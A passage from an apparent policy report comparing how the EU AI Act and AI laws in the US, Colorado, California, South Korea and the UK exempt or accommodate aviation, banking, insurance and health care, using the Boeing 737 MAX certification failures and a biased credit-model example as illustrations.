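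| Fundamental rights | None; EASA proposes an ethics assessment | Omitted |
| Largest fine | 4 per cent of annual turnover, for holders of EASA certificates | Higher percentage than the AI Act's 3 per cent |

Section B of Annex I of the AI Act lists the aviation regulation only as far as it concerns the design, production and sale of certain aircraft, "where it concerns unmanned aircraft" and their parts, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text. Read literally, this covers drones but not airliners. Another law firm, Squire Patton Boggs, reads it more broadly and tells aerospace companies that AI in type-certified aircraft is likely to be high-risk.

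Whether an airliner's AI counts as high-risk hardly affects safety duties, because the high-risk requirements don't bind the manufacturer either way. But if it isn't high-risk, Article 2(2) doesn't apply to it, so the doubt about whether the bans in Article 5 reach high-risk AI in cars and machinery doesn't extend to airliners. The Commission's duty to consider Articles 8 to 15 covers airliners in both cases, since it depends only on whether the AI is a safety component.

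### The Boeing 737 MAX

The best evidence against relying on a strong sector regulator also comes from aviation. On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, and on 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Addis Ababa. The two accidents killed 346 people. In both, a faulty sensor had triggered software called MCAS.

Boeing had given the 737 larger engines and mounted them further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. MCAS compensated by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. It relied on only one of the aircraft's two sensors that measure the angle between the wing and the airflow. When that sensor failed, MCAS kept pushing the nose down after the pilots pulled it up, and the Lion Air crew had to counter it more than twenty times.

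The safety assessment ranked the hazard too low. Boeing rated an unwanted activation as "major" in normal flight, assuming that pilots would recognise the problem and react within seconds. That rating allowed the company to rely on a single sensor, which a catastrophic rating would have ruled out. But in a 2012 simulator test, one of Boeing's pilots took more than ten seconds to respond and called the result catastrophic, according to a 2020 report by the transport committee of the US House of Representatives.

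Boeing then made the system stronger. An early version could move the stabiliser by 0.6 degrees at a time, and only at high speed. The final version could move it by 2.5 degrees and also worked at low speed. The US transport department's inspector general found that some test staff at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) knew of the change, but that key certification engineers and the officials who decided on pilot training did not. Airline pilots didn't know MCAS existed, because Boeing had asked the FAA to leave it out of the manual and the FAA had agreed.

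American law lets the FAA delegate certification work to the manufacturer's employees, who act on the agency's behalf while the company pays them. Boeing had about 1,500 people in this role, and the FAA office that oversaw them had fewer than 50. The inspector general found that the FAA had at first delegated 28 of the 87 certification plans for the MAX. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

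The system also reacted slowly after the first crash. The FAA estimated that, without a fix, the MAX could have as many as 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet. The agency reminded pilots of the emergency procedure and let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on new software. After the second crash, China and the EU grounded the MAX before the United States did. In a January 2021 agreement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

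Congress reformed the process in December 2020. The FAA must now approve the individual manufacturer employees who act on its behalf, and it may not delegate decisions on critical design features until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will behave. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical systems to the agency, and their employees have better protection if they report problems. Congress also barred the FAA from approving new airliners after the end of 2022 unless they had a modern cockpit alert system, but lifted that deadline for two unfinished versions of the MAX just before it expired. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight because of a manufacturing fault. The rules on design approval were never likely to catch such a fault, but investigators again criticised the FAA's oversight of Boeing.

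The MCAS case applies only partly to AI, because MCAS involved no machine learning. Programmers wrote its rules by hand, and the software did what its requirements specified. Tracing each line of code to a requirement doesn't protect against a wrong requirement. The AI Act would not have helped, because its definition of an AI system excludes programs that only execute rules written by people. Even if the Act had applied, it isn't clear that its assessment rules would have worked better. It lets many makers of high-risk systems assess themselves, and notified bodies are also paid by the manufacturers they assess.

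The lesson about pilots carries over to AI. At Levels 1 and 2, the safety of an AI system depends largely on a person noticing its mistakes in time, and the severity ranking will again depend on an estimate of how quickly that happens. EASA seems aware of this, since its summary for the Asian and Pacific authorities warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. A company whose runway detector fails once in a hundred thousand approaches will be tempted to claim that the pilot would notice by looking out of the window. After the MAX, an authority has little excuse not to test that claim in a simulator with ordinary airline crews who don't expect the failure.

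Delegation could also become harder to control. An FAA engineer with thirty years' experience could have understood MCAS from a two-page description if anyone had sent him the final version. To judge a trained model, an authority needs people who can independently examine the data and the statistics. If it can't hire them, it will rely on the manufacturer's experts even more than the FAA did.

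## How are banks and insurers treated?

The AI Act still applies to banks and insurers. Article 2(2), which exempts cars and aircraft from the high-risk requirements, doesn't cover credit models because Annex I lists only product laws. Finance gets two milder concessions. A bank that follows its existing governance rules counts as complying with some of the Act's duties, and the authority that already supervises the bank normally enforces the Act as well.

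The arrangement concerns a whole industry. The European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency that coordinates bank supervisors, reports in *Rising application of AI in EU banking and payments sector* (2025) that 92 per cent of EU banks use AI and the rest are testing or discussing it. Only a few of those uses are high-risk.

### Credit scores and insurance premiums

Annex III of the Act lists two financial uses of AI: judging a person's creditworthiness or giving them a credit score, and assessing risks and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance. The duties for both start on 2 December 2027. The list does not cover lending to companies, or car insurance, even though drivers must have it by law.

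AI that detects financial fraud is exempt from the credit-scoring entry, and the Act's preamble also leaves out AI that calculates how much capital a bank or insurer must hold. There are good reasons for the fraud exemption, since fraud hurts customers too and a bank shouldn't have to show a fraudster how it caught him. But the boundary is awkward when a lender runs every application through a fraud filter before scoring it. A woman who has just moved country, with a new address and phone number, could trip the filter and be refused a loan. The high-risk duties would not apply to the filter, although they would have applied to her credit score.

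Article 6(3) exempts some low-risk systems from Annex III, but it is of little use to lenders because it does not cover systems that profile people. Lenders may have a better chance of arguing that their models are not AI. Many still score customers with logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method, and the Commission's 2025 guidelines on the definition of AI left room to argue that such simple models fall outside it. If that argument succeeds, a lender could avoid the duties by keeping its old scorecard, even if the scorecard is unfair.

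### Seven provisions, two real exemptions

The special treatment of finance is scattered over six articles of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024).

| Provision | Duty | What a bank or insurer may do | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 17(4) | Quality management by the provider | Follow financial governance rules instead | Risk management, monitoring after launch and incident reporting |
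| Article 18(3) | Keeping the technical file | Keep it with the documents that financial law requires | The whole file |
| Article 19(2) | Keeping logs, as provider | Same | The logs |
| Article 26(5) | Monitoring the system in use, as deployer | Follow financial governance rules instead | Suspending a dangerous system and reporting it |
| Article 26(6) | Keeping logs, as deployer | Keep them with the documents that financial law requires | The logs |
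| Article 72(4) | Monitoring after launch, as provider | Merge it into existing monitoring, if protection is equivalent | The substance of the duty |
| Article 73(9) | Reporting serious incidents | Report only breaches of fundamental rights, if another law has equivalent reporting duties | Reports of those breaches |

Only Articles 17(4) and 26(5) of the EU AI Act replace a duty. The provisions on files and logs only specify where a bank keeps those records, and Article 72(4) lets it build the required post-market monitoring into a system it already has. This is consistent with the preamble's term "limited derogations". Recital 158 extends the same regime to insurers and insurance intermediaries.

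Article 17(4) gives banks more leeway than manufacturers get. Under Article 2(13), the Commission may switch off an AI Act duty only after finding that a product law protects people equally well. No such finding is required for banks. EU banking law requires clear responsibilities, sound risk management and internal controls, but it is much less specific than Article 17, which lists procedures for collecting, labelling and filtering data, among other things. Article 17(4) does add that harmonised standards "shall be taken into account", so a supervisor could expect a bank to look at EN 18286, the new standard on quality management. The loss is also limited because banks must still meet the data requirements in Article 10, though they gain some freedom in how they organise the work.

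The reporting provision exempts even less. An AI system that scores borrowers will rarely kill anyone or disrupt critical infrastructure, so most of its serious incidents will be breaches of fundamental rights, such as discrimination, which must still be reported under Article 73(9). It is also doubtful whether financial law has an equivalent duty to report them. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) makes banks report major IT incidents, but this doesn't cover a model that treats one group unfairly while running without technical faults.

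Everything else in the high-risk regime applies without a shortcut:

- Articles 9 to 15, although Article 9(10) lets a bank fold the risk management into its own procedures.
- The conformity assessment, the declaration of conformity and registration in the EU database.
- The deployer's duties to appoint competent people to oversee the system, to check that its input data are suitable and to tell applicants that the bank is using it.
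- The applicant's right to an explanation under Article 86.

The Act is stricter with finance than with most industries in one respect. Article 27 requires some users of AI to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before putting it into use. This duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and anyone who uses AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. It does not apply to an ordinary employer that uses AI to filter job applications.

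The shortcuts apply to financial institutions with governance rules of their own. A credit bureau or a software firm that sells scores to banks usually has no such rules, so it must build the full quality management system. A bank that buys those scores can still use the provisions for deployers.

### One credit model, duty by duty

A bank that trains a model on its past customers' records and uses it to decide on consumer loans is both the provider and the deployer.

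| Duty | Which rule satisfies it |
|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | The AI Act; the bank may extend its credit-risk procedures, but must add risks to applicants |
| Data and bias (Article 10) | The AI Act in full; the EBA's lending guidelines also ask banks to detect and prevent bias |
| Technical file (Articles 11 and 18) | The AI Act for the contents, banking law for the filing |
| Logs (Articles 12, 19 and 26) | The AI Act for the contents, banking law for the filing |
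| Instructions for the loan officers (Article 13) | The AI Act |
| Human oversight (Articles 14 and 26) | The AI Act; consumer credit law separately lets applicants ask for a human review |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | The AI Act; work done for DORA helps but does not count as compliance |
| Quality management (Article 17) | Banking governance rules, except for the three parts that remain |
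| Monitoring (Articles 26 and 72) | Governance rules for the bank as deployer; existing model monitoring for the bank as provider, if it protects people equally well |
| Incident reports (Article 73) | The AI Act, at least for breaches of fundamental rights |
| Check before use (Article 43) | The bank's own assessment, with no notified body |
| Effects on fundamental rights (Article 27) | The AI Act; the bank may reuse parts of its data protection assessment |
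| Explanation to a refused applicant (Article 86) | Consumer credit and data protection law where they give this right, otherwise the AI Act |

The bank can't use the cybersecurity shortcut in Article 42(3) either, because the Cyber Resilience Act covers only products that companies put on the market, and the bank uses this model only internally.

Of the rows in the table, banking practice alone is least likely to cover the one on data and bias. Suppose 9,000 applicants from the majority and 1,000 from an ethnic minority ask for a loan. The model accepts 80 per cent of the first group and 40 per cent of the second, and 2 per cent of the borrowers in each group fail to repay. The bank has made 7,600 loans and suffered 152 defaults, so the model is excellent by the usual measures of credit risk. But if 500 of the 600 rejected minority applicants were as reliable as the customers it accepted,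 the bank's loss figures would not show that it had refused 500 good borrowers, because it never lent to them.

The gap in acceptance rates doesn't prove discrimination, since incomes or debts may differ between the groups. An examiner could compare borrowers with the same score. If those from the minority repay noticeably more often, the model underrates them. This test requires the bank to know who belongs to the minority, which most European lenders don't record. The new Article 4a permits a bank to process such data to find and correct bias, but only if other data is insufficient, few people have access, and the bank deletes the data afterwards.

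The exemption for older systems covers any model that the bank puts into service before 2 December 2027. A credit model from 2027 will predict worse each year as people's jobs, debts and habits change, so the bank's own monitoring should push the bank towards a redesign that ends the exemption.

### The European Banking Authority's comparison

The EBA compared the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems with EU banking and payments law, focusing on credit scoring, and published the results in a factsheet on 21 November 2025. Bird & Bird's *Recent developments on the interplay between AI and financial institutions* reports that the EBA found no significant contradictions. The EBA described the Act as complementary to banking law, expected banks to have to do some work to integrate the two, and saw no immediate need for new or revised guidelines.

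The finding reassures banks that obeying one law won't mean breaking another. It is much weaker evidence on whether banking law protects borrowers, because two laws can't contradict each other on a subject that one of them ignores. The word "complementary" counts against a full carve-out, since Articles 9 to 15 would be redundant if banking law already imposed the same requirements. The exercise also leaves out other lending questions, such as how to treat fraud filters, and a factsheet can't settle how a supervisor would judge a particular model.

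Insurance has no close equivalent. In August 2025 EIOPA, the EBA's counterpart for insurance, issued an opinion on how existing insurance law applies to AI. The opinion covers only systems that the AI Act neither bans nor classes as high-risk, so a life insurer can't use it to work out which of the Act's duties for high-risk systems insurance law already covers.

Life and health insurers need that comparison more than banks do, because their business depends on treating people differently. An insurer may charge a 60-year-old more than a 30-year-old for life cover, but since December 2012 it may not charge men and women different prices. A model given a customer's occupation, shopping habits and medical history can often infer their sex and price accordingly. Article 10 would oblige the provider to check for this. Without it, insurance supervisors would have to derive the same test from general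 duties of fair treatment.

### Who enforces the Act in a bank

Under Article 74(6), the national authority that supervises a financial institution also enforces the AI Act there when the AI is directly connected with financial services. The financial supervisor therefore oversees a bank's credit model but not its recruitment software. Member states may choose another authority if they ensure coordination.

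The 2026 amendment had to protect this arrangement because the amendment gave the AI Office exclusive supervision of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The new Article 75(1) exempts systems covered by Article 74(6) that financial institutions provide. The legislators explained in the preamble to Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 that responsibility should in some cases stay with national authorities, particularly where specific sectoral supervision exists.

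The exception's limits may cause trouble in two cases. First, it covers only systems "provided by" financial institutions. If an AI company built a loan-scoring tool on its own model and sold it to a bank, the AI Office would supervise the company, while the bank's supervisor would oversee how the bank used the tool. Either authority could then be responsible for dealing with an unfair score, depending on who caused it. Second, the exception applies only to the rule on general-purpose models. Article 75(1) also gives the AI Office supervision of systems that form part of very large online platforms, with no exception for finance. If a marketplace offered its sellers loans through its own lending arm, two authorities might both claim to supervise the scoring system.

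The case for having financial supervisors oversee banks' use of AI is mostly practical. They already inspect banks, can demand documents and question managers, and know whom to ask. Since the late 2000s they have examined the statistical models large banks use to calculate their capital requirements, so they have staff who can read a validation report. A general AI authority would have to learn all this, and banks would face an additional inspector. Financial supervisors can also restrict a bank's business, which gives them more leverage than an authority that can only impose fines.

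The promise of a single supervisor doesn't quite hold for the largest banks in the euro area. The European Central Bank supervises them directly, but Article 74(6) of the AI Act makes national authorities responsible for enforcing the Act. Those authorities must pass on to the central bank any information that might be relevant to its work. National staff also work in the central bank's supervisory teams, so the knowledge isn't lost.

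The main objection is that prudential supervisors exist to keep banks solvent, and the bank in the example was solvent and profitable while treating 500 people unfairly. A supervisor who checks only whether the model predicts defaults will be satisfied with it. Some countries reduce the problem by also making a financial authority responsible for protecting customers. The Netherlands has one authority for the soundness of banks and another for their conduct. A member state that had its conduct authority enforce the AI Act would avoid much of the conflict. The Act allows this but does not require it.

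Outside bodies could catch problems that a financial supervisor misses, but the 2026 amendment made this harder. Under the 2024 text, an equality body could ask a company directly for the documents it kept under the Act. Article 77 now requires the request to go through the market surveillance authority, which for a credit model is normally the financial supervisor. That authority must respond without undue delay, and equality bodies keep any direct powers they have under other laws. The arrangement is still odd if the equality body suspects that the supervisor has overlooked something.

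### The American alternative

No general federal AI law applies to US banks, so their supervisors' guidance on models carries much more weight. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, told banks to manage "model risk" by testing models before use, monitoring them afterwards and exposing them to "effective challenge", meaning criticism from independent experts with enough standing to force changes. The guidance wasn't law, but examiners routinely criticised banks that fell short of it.

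The industry wanted changes. In a letter to the White House science office, the Consumer Bankers Association (2025) called the guidance an effective foundation even for AI, but argued that clarifying it would make AI easier to adopt. The agencies replaced it on 17 April 2026 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which they issued jointly. It keeps validation, monitoring and effective challenge, and it expects banks to understand the models they buy from vendors even if the vendor withholds the code. Four changes weaken it as a safeguard:

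- Ignoring it "will not result in supervisory criticism", although agencies may still act against violations of law or unsafe practices.
- The agencies expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.
- Model risk now means adverse *financial* consequences. The 2011 text spoke of adverse consequences in general.
- It does not cover generative AI, which produces text or other content, or agentic AI, which takes actions by itself. The agencies call both "novel and rapidly evolving" and leave the choice of controls to each bank's own governance.

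The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the version of the guidance for national banks, also withdrew the agency's 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models. It announced plans for a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future". According to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), the agencies were still planning the request in July.

The detailed guidance covers conventional scorecards, the kind of model that supervisors understand best, but not a language model that reads an applicant's bank statements and recommends a refusal. This is nearly the opposite of what one would expect. In the EU, the language model would certainly be high-risk, and so would the scorecard if it counts as AI.

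The OCC filled part of the gap on 4 November, when it announced a framework for examiners in *Super Intelligence* (2026), using the name that a recent executive order gives to AI. The framework (OCC, 2026) covers generative and agentic systems in particular and mentions credit decisions among their uses. It ranks risk by what could go wrong and how much authority the system has, so a simple rule-following agent that can move money may be riskier than an advanced model that drafts memos. This is sensible, and it covers hand-written rules that the AI Act's definition of AI leaves out. But the framework uses "may" and "could" throughout and, as Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) points out, sets no enforceable standards and no new expectations for banks.

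Other authorities have moved in a different direction. State agencies supervise about 79 per cent of American banks, and Pape reported in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026) that their umbrella group had published questions, document requests and risk tiers for examiners. A week later, state attorneys general urged Congress to reverse the federal agencies' course on agentic AI (Pape, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, 2026). In October, Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes reported that regulators were stepping up their own efforts to contain AI risks (*Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*, 2026).

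Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argues that examiners have tools they can use without new rules. They do have powers to inspect, but their agencies have made those powers harder to use. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked the agencies to drop recent policies that set a higher threshold for criticising a bank, because these could obstruct oversight of AI.

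This guidance would have little effect on the bank with the 500 rejected borrowers, since its model does the bank no significant financial harm. American fair-lending law does bind the bank, which must give refused applicants specific reasons and may not discriminate by race. But in July 2025 the OCC told its examiners to stop looking for disparate impact, which is discrimination shown by results without proof of intent. A model that was never given anyone's ethnicity will seldom leave any other evidence of discrimination.

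## Do AI laws outside the EU exempt the same sectors?

AI laws outside the EU often make exceptions for health care and finance, but seldom for machinery, cars or aircraft. The main reason is that American state laws on high-risk AI deal with decisions about people, such as who gets a job or a loan, so they don't cover things like a forklift's brakes. South Korea's law does cover products, but it lets regulated companies rely on work they have done under other laws instead of exempting them. The United Kingdom has no general AI law, so it has no such exemptions.

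### Colorado's first attempt

The Colorado General Assembly (2024) passed one of the first broad American laws on high-risk AI. Companies had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI that made, or substantially influenced, important decisions about people. Companies that used such systems also had to run a risk-management programme, assess each system's impact, explain refusals and offer an appeal.

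Legislators wrote a different exemption for each regulated sector:

- Banks and credit unions counted as fully compliant if their supervisors examined them under published AI rules or guidance "substantially equivalent to or more stringent than" the Act. At a minimum, these had to require regular audits for discrimination and action to reduce it.
- Insurers counted as compliant if they came under Colorado's own insurance law on algorithms and predictive models. Nobody had to compare that law with the Act.
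- Systems that a federal agency had approved or cleared, such as medical devices, were outside the Act, again without any comparison.
- Health providers were exempt when AI gave them recommendations that they then had to act on, but only if the recommendations were not high-risk. Since nearly all the Act's duties applied only to high-risk systems, this exemption was worth very little.

Anyone who claimed an exemption had to prove that it applied.

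Colorado's test for exempting banks from the Act was strict, and most would probably have failed it because the federal model-risk guidance of April 2026 does not require audits for discrimination. Banks would have had to comply with the Act until their supervisors wrote stronger rules. This gave them a reason to want stronger federal rules, which an unconditional exemption does not give an industry.

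The exemption for federally approved systems was much looser. The FDA examines whether a device is safe and effective, so a device could have been exempt from a law against discrimination without anyone having checked it for discrimination.

### The 2026 rewrite

Colorado's 2024 Act never took effect. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. Elon Musk's company xAI then sued, and the US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* reports that a magistrate judge suspended enforcement in April after all the parties, including Colorado's attorney general, requested a pause.

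On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which applies to decisions from 1 January 2027. It drops the risk-management programmes, the impact assessments and the duty of reasonable care, as the law firm Davis Polk points out. The remaining duties mostly concern disclosure and review. A company must tell people that it uses automated technology in a decision. If the result is bad for them, it must explain the technology's role within 30 days, let them correct wrong data and offer human review "to the extent commercially reasonable".

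The new exemptions are narrower for banks and broader for hospitals, so lawyers have described them in nearly opposite ways. Mondaq reports that legislators removed the conditional exemptions for federally regulated companies, bringing many more into scope, while the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) lists new accommodations for health providers, insurers, creditors, schools and medical devices.

Colorado now gives lenders only a small concession. Federal law already requires them to send refused applicants a notice, and they need not send a second one if the federal notice also contains what Colorado requires. Applicants still have the rights to correction and human review. According to the law firm Cooley, companies covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the federal financial privacy law, have no general exemption. Fraud prevention is outside Colorado's law, much as it is in the EU.

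Hospitals, by contrast, are almost entirely exempt. The main duties don't apply to health providers and plans covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, or to their contractors. The exemption applies whether or not HIPAA or any other law has rules on AI. Providers qualify only if they operate from a location in Colorado, so a telemedicine company that treats Coloradans from Texas has to comply.

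Suppose a Denver hospital uses a model to choose which chronically ill patients get extra nursing support. American health systems have used such a model that ranked patients by past spending. It underrated the needs of Black patients because insurers had spent less on them than on equally sick white patients. The 2024 Act would have required the hospital to look for this kind of bias. Under the 2026 law, the hospital only has to give patients a general notice that it uses advanced technologies.

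The patients could still sue under Colorado's anti-discrimination law, because the exemption leaves the section on liability in force. But the AI law doesn't require the hospital to keep records or explain its choice, so they would probably never find out that they had grounds to sue. If the hospital used AI to reject a nurse's job application, the nurse would be entitled to an explanation and could ask for a human review, because the exemptions for hospitals and insurers don't cover employment decisions.

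Medical devices are exempt if they are "subject to oversight" by the FDA. This is wider than the 2024 wording because the FDA oversees many low-risk devices that it never reviews before sale.

Insurers still count as compliant in their insurance business because they come under the state insurance law. This exemption has a stronger basis than the one for hospitals, since the insurance law deals with unfair discrimination by algorithms and has its own regulator, the insurance commissioner. But the exemption applies regardless of how thorough the commissioner's rules are. According to the National Law Review, Colorado also passed narrower AI laws in 2026, including one on health-insurance coverage decisions. Sector laws are therefore covering some of what the general law leaves out.

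### Who will enforce the new law, and when

Colorado's attorney general can seek up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Until 2030, he must normally first give a company 60 days to fix a violation if he thinks it can be fixed, unless it was knowing or repeated. He must also write detailed rules before 1 January. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* records a first draft on 11 August and a public hearing on 26 October.

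Technology and banking groups complained at the hearing about the short timetable and conflicts with existing laws, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. The privacy organisation EPIC and two other consumer groups asked for stronger rules.

A dispute over which systems the law covers affects every sector. The law covers a system only if its output "materially influences" a decision. The October draft would presume such influence whenever the person deciding had reviewed the output and the decision matched it. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects for the US Chamber of Commerce that this confuses correlation with causation, because a trained reviewer may reach the same conclusion independently. The objection is logically fair, but a company can rebut the presumption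 with evidence of an independent review. Without the presumption, a refused applicant or the attorney general would have to prove what the reviewer was thinking.

Enforcement may start after the duties take effect. LawFuel reports that the court's suspension also covers the new law. By its account, xAI has 28 days after the state finishes its rules to ask for an injunction, and the suspension lasts until 14 days after the court decides. The attorney general has separately promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. Crenshaw complains that this promise is not binding, and he wants the rules themselves to include a grace period of at least twelve months.

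### California exempts data

California's rules on automated decisions also start on 1 January 2027. They are part of the state's general privacy law, so they apply only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as about $28 million in annual revenue. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares them with Colorado's rules. Both cover lending, housing, education, employment and health care, but only Colorado's also cover insurance and government services.

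California's definition is much narrower. Its rules cover a system only if it replaces human decision-making. A system is out of scope if a person understands its output, considers other relevant information and has authority to change the result. A lender whose loan officers check each score in this way is therefore exempt in California but not necessarily in Colorado. For the systems it covers, California gives people more rights, because a company must generally offer either a way to opt out or an appeal to a human.

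California's sector exemption applies to types of data. The state's privacy law does not cover patient records under HIPAA or personal information that falls under the federal financial privacy law. Lending and health care are on the list of covered decisions, but the rules exclude most of what a bank knows about a loan applicant or a hospital knows about a patient. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) notes that Colorado's law covers data sets that California's rules exempt.

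California has no equivalence test. Privacy law controls who may see an applicant's bank statements, but even a fully effective privacy law doesn't stop a model from misreading them.

### South Korea keeps regulated firms inside the law

South Korea's AI Basic Act and its enforcement decree took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. An overview from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes three sets of duties: transparency for generative and high-impact AI, safety requirements for the most advanced models, and broader governance for high-impact AI.

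The list of high-impact areas is closer to the EU's than to Colorado's, because it includes physical hazards as well as decisions about people. It covers energy, drinking water, nuclear facilities, health care, medical devices, transport, biometric analysis in criminal investigations, hiring and loans, public services, and school pupil assessment. The government can add areas by decree.

Instead of excluding sectors, Korean legislators chose to treat a company as having met its duties for high-impact AI if it takes corresponding measures under another law. The government gives the Digital Medical Products Act as its example. It settled on this approach after consulting the bodies responsible for medicines, finance, nuclear safety, industry and personal data. If the other law has no corresponding measure, the company should have to follow the AI Basic Act, so a regulatory gap is less likely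 than in Colorado's hospitals.

How much protection people lose depends largely on how closely a sector's own measures must match the duties they replace. Korea's financial regulator has a verification system for AI credit scoring which, according to Morrison Foerster, checks whether credit bureaus chose their algorithms and variables reasonably and whether the models are statistically significant. A model that wrongly refuses hundreds of reliable borrowers from a minority could pass both checks. Borrowers would lose protection if the government accepted this verification as a substitute for all the high-impact duties, including human oversight, but would lose little if it counted only towards the matching duty.

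Korean carmakers mostly certify their own vehicles, as American ones do, so relying on vehicle law in Korea would not bring in the outside examination that European type-approval provides. A vehicle exemption from general AI law that is a fair exchange in the EU can therefore be a weak one in Korea.

Industry thought even this was too demanding. The technology trade association CCIA (2025) raised serious concerns about how the draft decree classified systems as high-impact. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the US think tank ITIF, recommends that sector ministries write and enforce the rules for medical AI, financial AI and self-driving cars, and that the national AI committee lose its power to dictate regulatory changes. That would move Korea closer to the British model.

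Critics on the other side doubted that the law would have much force. A commentary on the draft decree, also published by IAPP, called its regulatory functions largely symbolic because the government had delayed the consequences and narrowed the reach. The largest administrative fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

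### The United Kingdom relies on its regulators

In 2023 the British government set out five principles for AI, among them safety, fairness and accountability, and asked existing regulators to apply them within their own fields. It did not write the principles into law. Regulators' demands therefore depend on powers that they already had, and these vary a lot:

- Finance: the Bank of England's supervisors expect the larger banks to control the risks of their models, including AI. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has no special AI rules and relies on general duties, such as the duty to deliver good outcomes for retail customers.
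- Medicine: software with a medical purpose is a medical device, but under the older British rules much of it falls into the lowest risk class, where manufacturers declare their own compliance.
- Cars: the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The full approval system has yet to start.
- Recruitment: no regulator is in charge of the sector. Job applicants depend on equality and data protection law.

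The Automated Vehicles Act shows the sector-by-sector approach at its best, because Parliament set a clear standard for one industry that was more specific than any general law could have been. The approach is weaker in fields without such a statute. In its 2023 paper, the government accepted that some AI risks fall between regulators' remits. In May 2024 the House of Commons science committee judged the £10 million set aside to prepare regulators for AI clearly insufficient. The Treasury Committee warned in January 2026 that the financial authorities' "wait-and-see" approach exposed consumers and the financial system to serious harm. It asked the FCA to explain by the end of the year how its consumer rules apply to AI.

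The UK's Labour government, elected in 2024, had planned binding rules only for the companies that develop the most powerful models, according to Bird & Bird's *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*. No government bill has followed, and the legislative programme of 13 May 2026 again contained no AI bill (Jones, 2026, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*). The law firm DLA Piper (2026) concluded that the government had chosen to include AI in reforms of particular sectors. Two months earlier, an opinion piece in Computer Weekly had called for legislation across all sectors. A private member's bill from a peer, which would have created an AI authority to look for gaps between regulators, lapsed when the parliamentary session ended.

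The UK government has announced a Regulating for Growth Bill, which would let companies test products, including AI, under a temporary relaxation of existing rules (Osborne Clarke, *Regulatory Outlook*). According to the official notes, quoted in Lewis Silkin (2026), this is aimed at sectors where existing frameworks "currently slow innovation". Departments would also gain powers to revise or repeal rules they consider outdated (Bacudo, 2026, *UK sets out Bill to speed AI regulation & sandboxes*). A European carmaker exempt from the AI Act must still meet vehicle law, but Britain has no general AI law, so a relaxation there would remove part of the only rules that apply. The effect would depend on the conditions attached to each trial, which could be strict.

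### The conditions side by side

| Jurisdiction | Exempted industry | Device | Equivalence test | If sector law is silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado, 2024 Act (never in effect) | Banks | Deemed compliance | Supervisors' rules at least substantially equivalent | The AI law applies |
| Colorado from 2027 | Lenders, for notices only | Deemed compliance | Federal notice must contain what Colorado requires | The AI law applies |
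| Colorado from 2027 | Insurers | Deemed compliance; the insurance commissioner supervises | None | The commissioner may write rules |
| Colorado from 2027 | Health providers and health plans | Exclusion | None | A general notice, and anti-discrimination law |
| Colorado from 2027 | Medical devices under FDA oversight | Exclusion | None | Federal device law and anti-discrimination law |
| California from 2027 | Banks and health providers, through their data | Exclusion; narrow definition | None | Privacy and anti-discrimination law |
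| South Korea | Firms with corresponding duties under other laws | Deemed compliance; delayed fines | Corresponding measures | The AI Basic Act should apply |
| United Kingdom | None, as there is no general AI law | None | None | Data protection, equality and general safety law |

Colorado has used five of the six devices, if we count its repeated delays and its definition that excludes fraud filters. It has not used relocation, because its legislators never ordered a sector regulator to write matching rules, as the EU did for machinery.

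The strength of a sector's own AI rules doesn't explain whether it gets an exemption. Colorado exempts two sectors from the main duties of its AI law: insurers, which have their own law on algorithms, and hospitals, whose exemption rests on a privacy law. In the EU, banks have years of experience with model validation but received much smaller concessions than forklift manufacturers. Industries with a familiar regulator seem to find it easier to argue for an exemption, whether or not that regulator has done much about AI. Employers, who have no single regulator, get no general exemption in the EU, Colorado or California.

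Many other countries also rely on older institutions. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) found that four in five of the responsible bodies had mandates older than general-purpose AI, and that only 22 per cent of the provisions were in binding law. The study covers rules for general-purpose AI, so these figures don't measure how well hospitals or banks are supervised.

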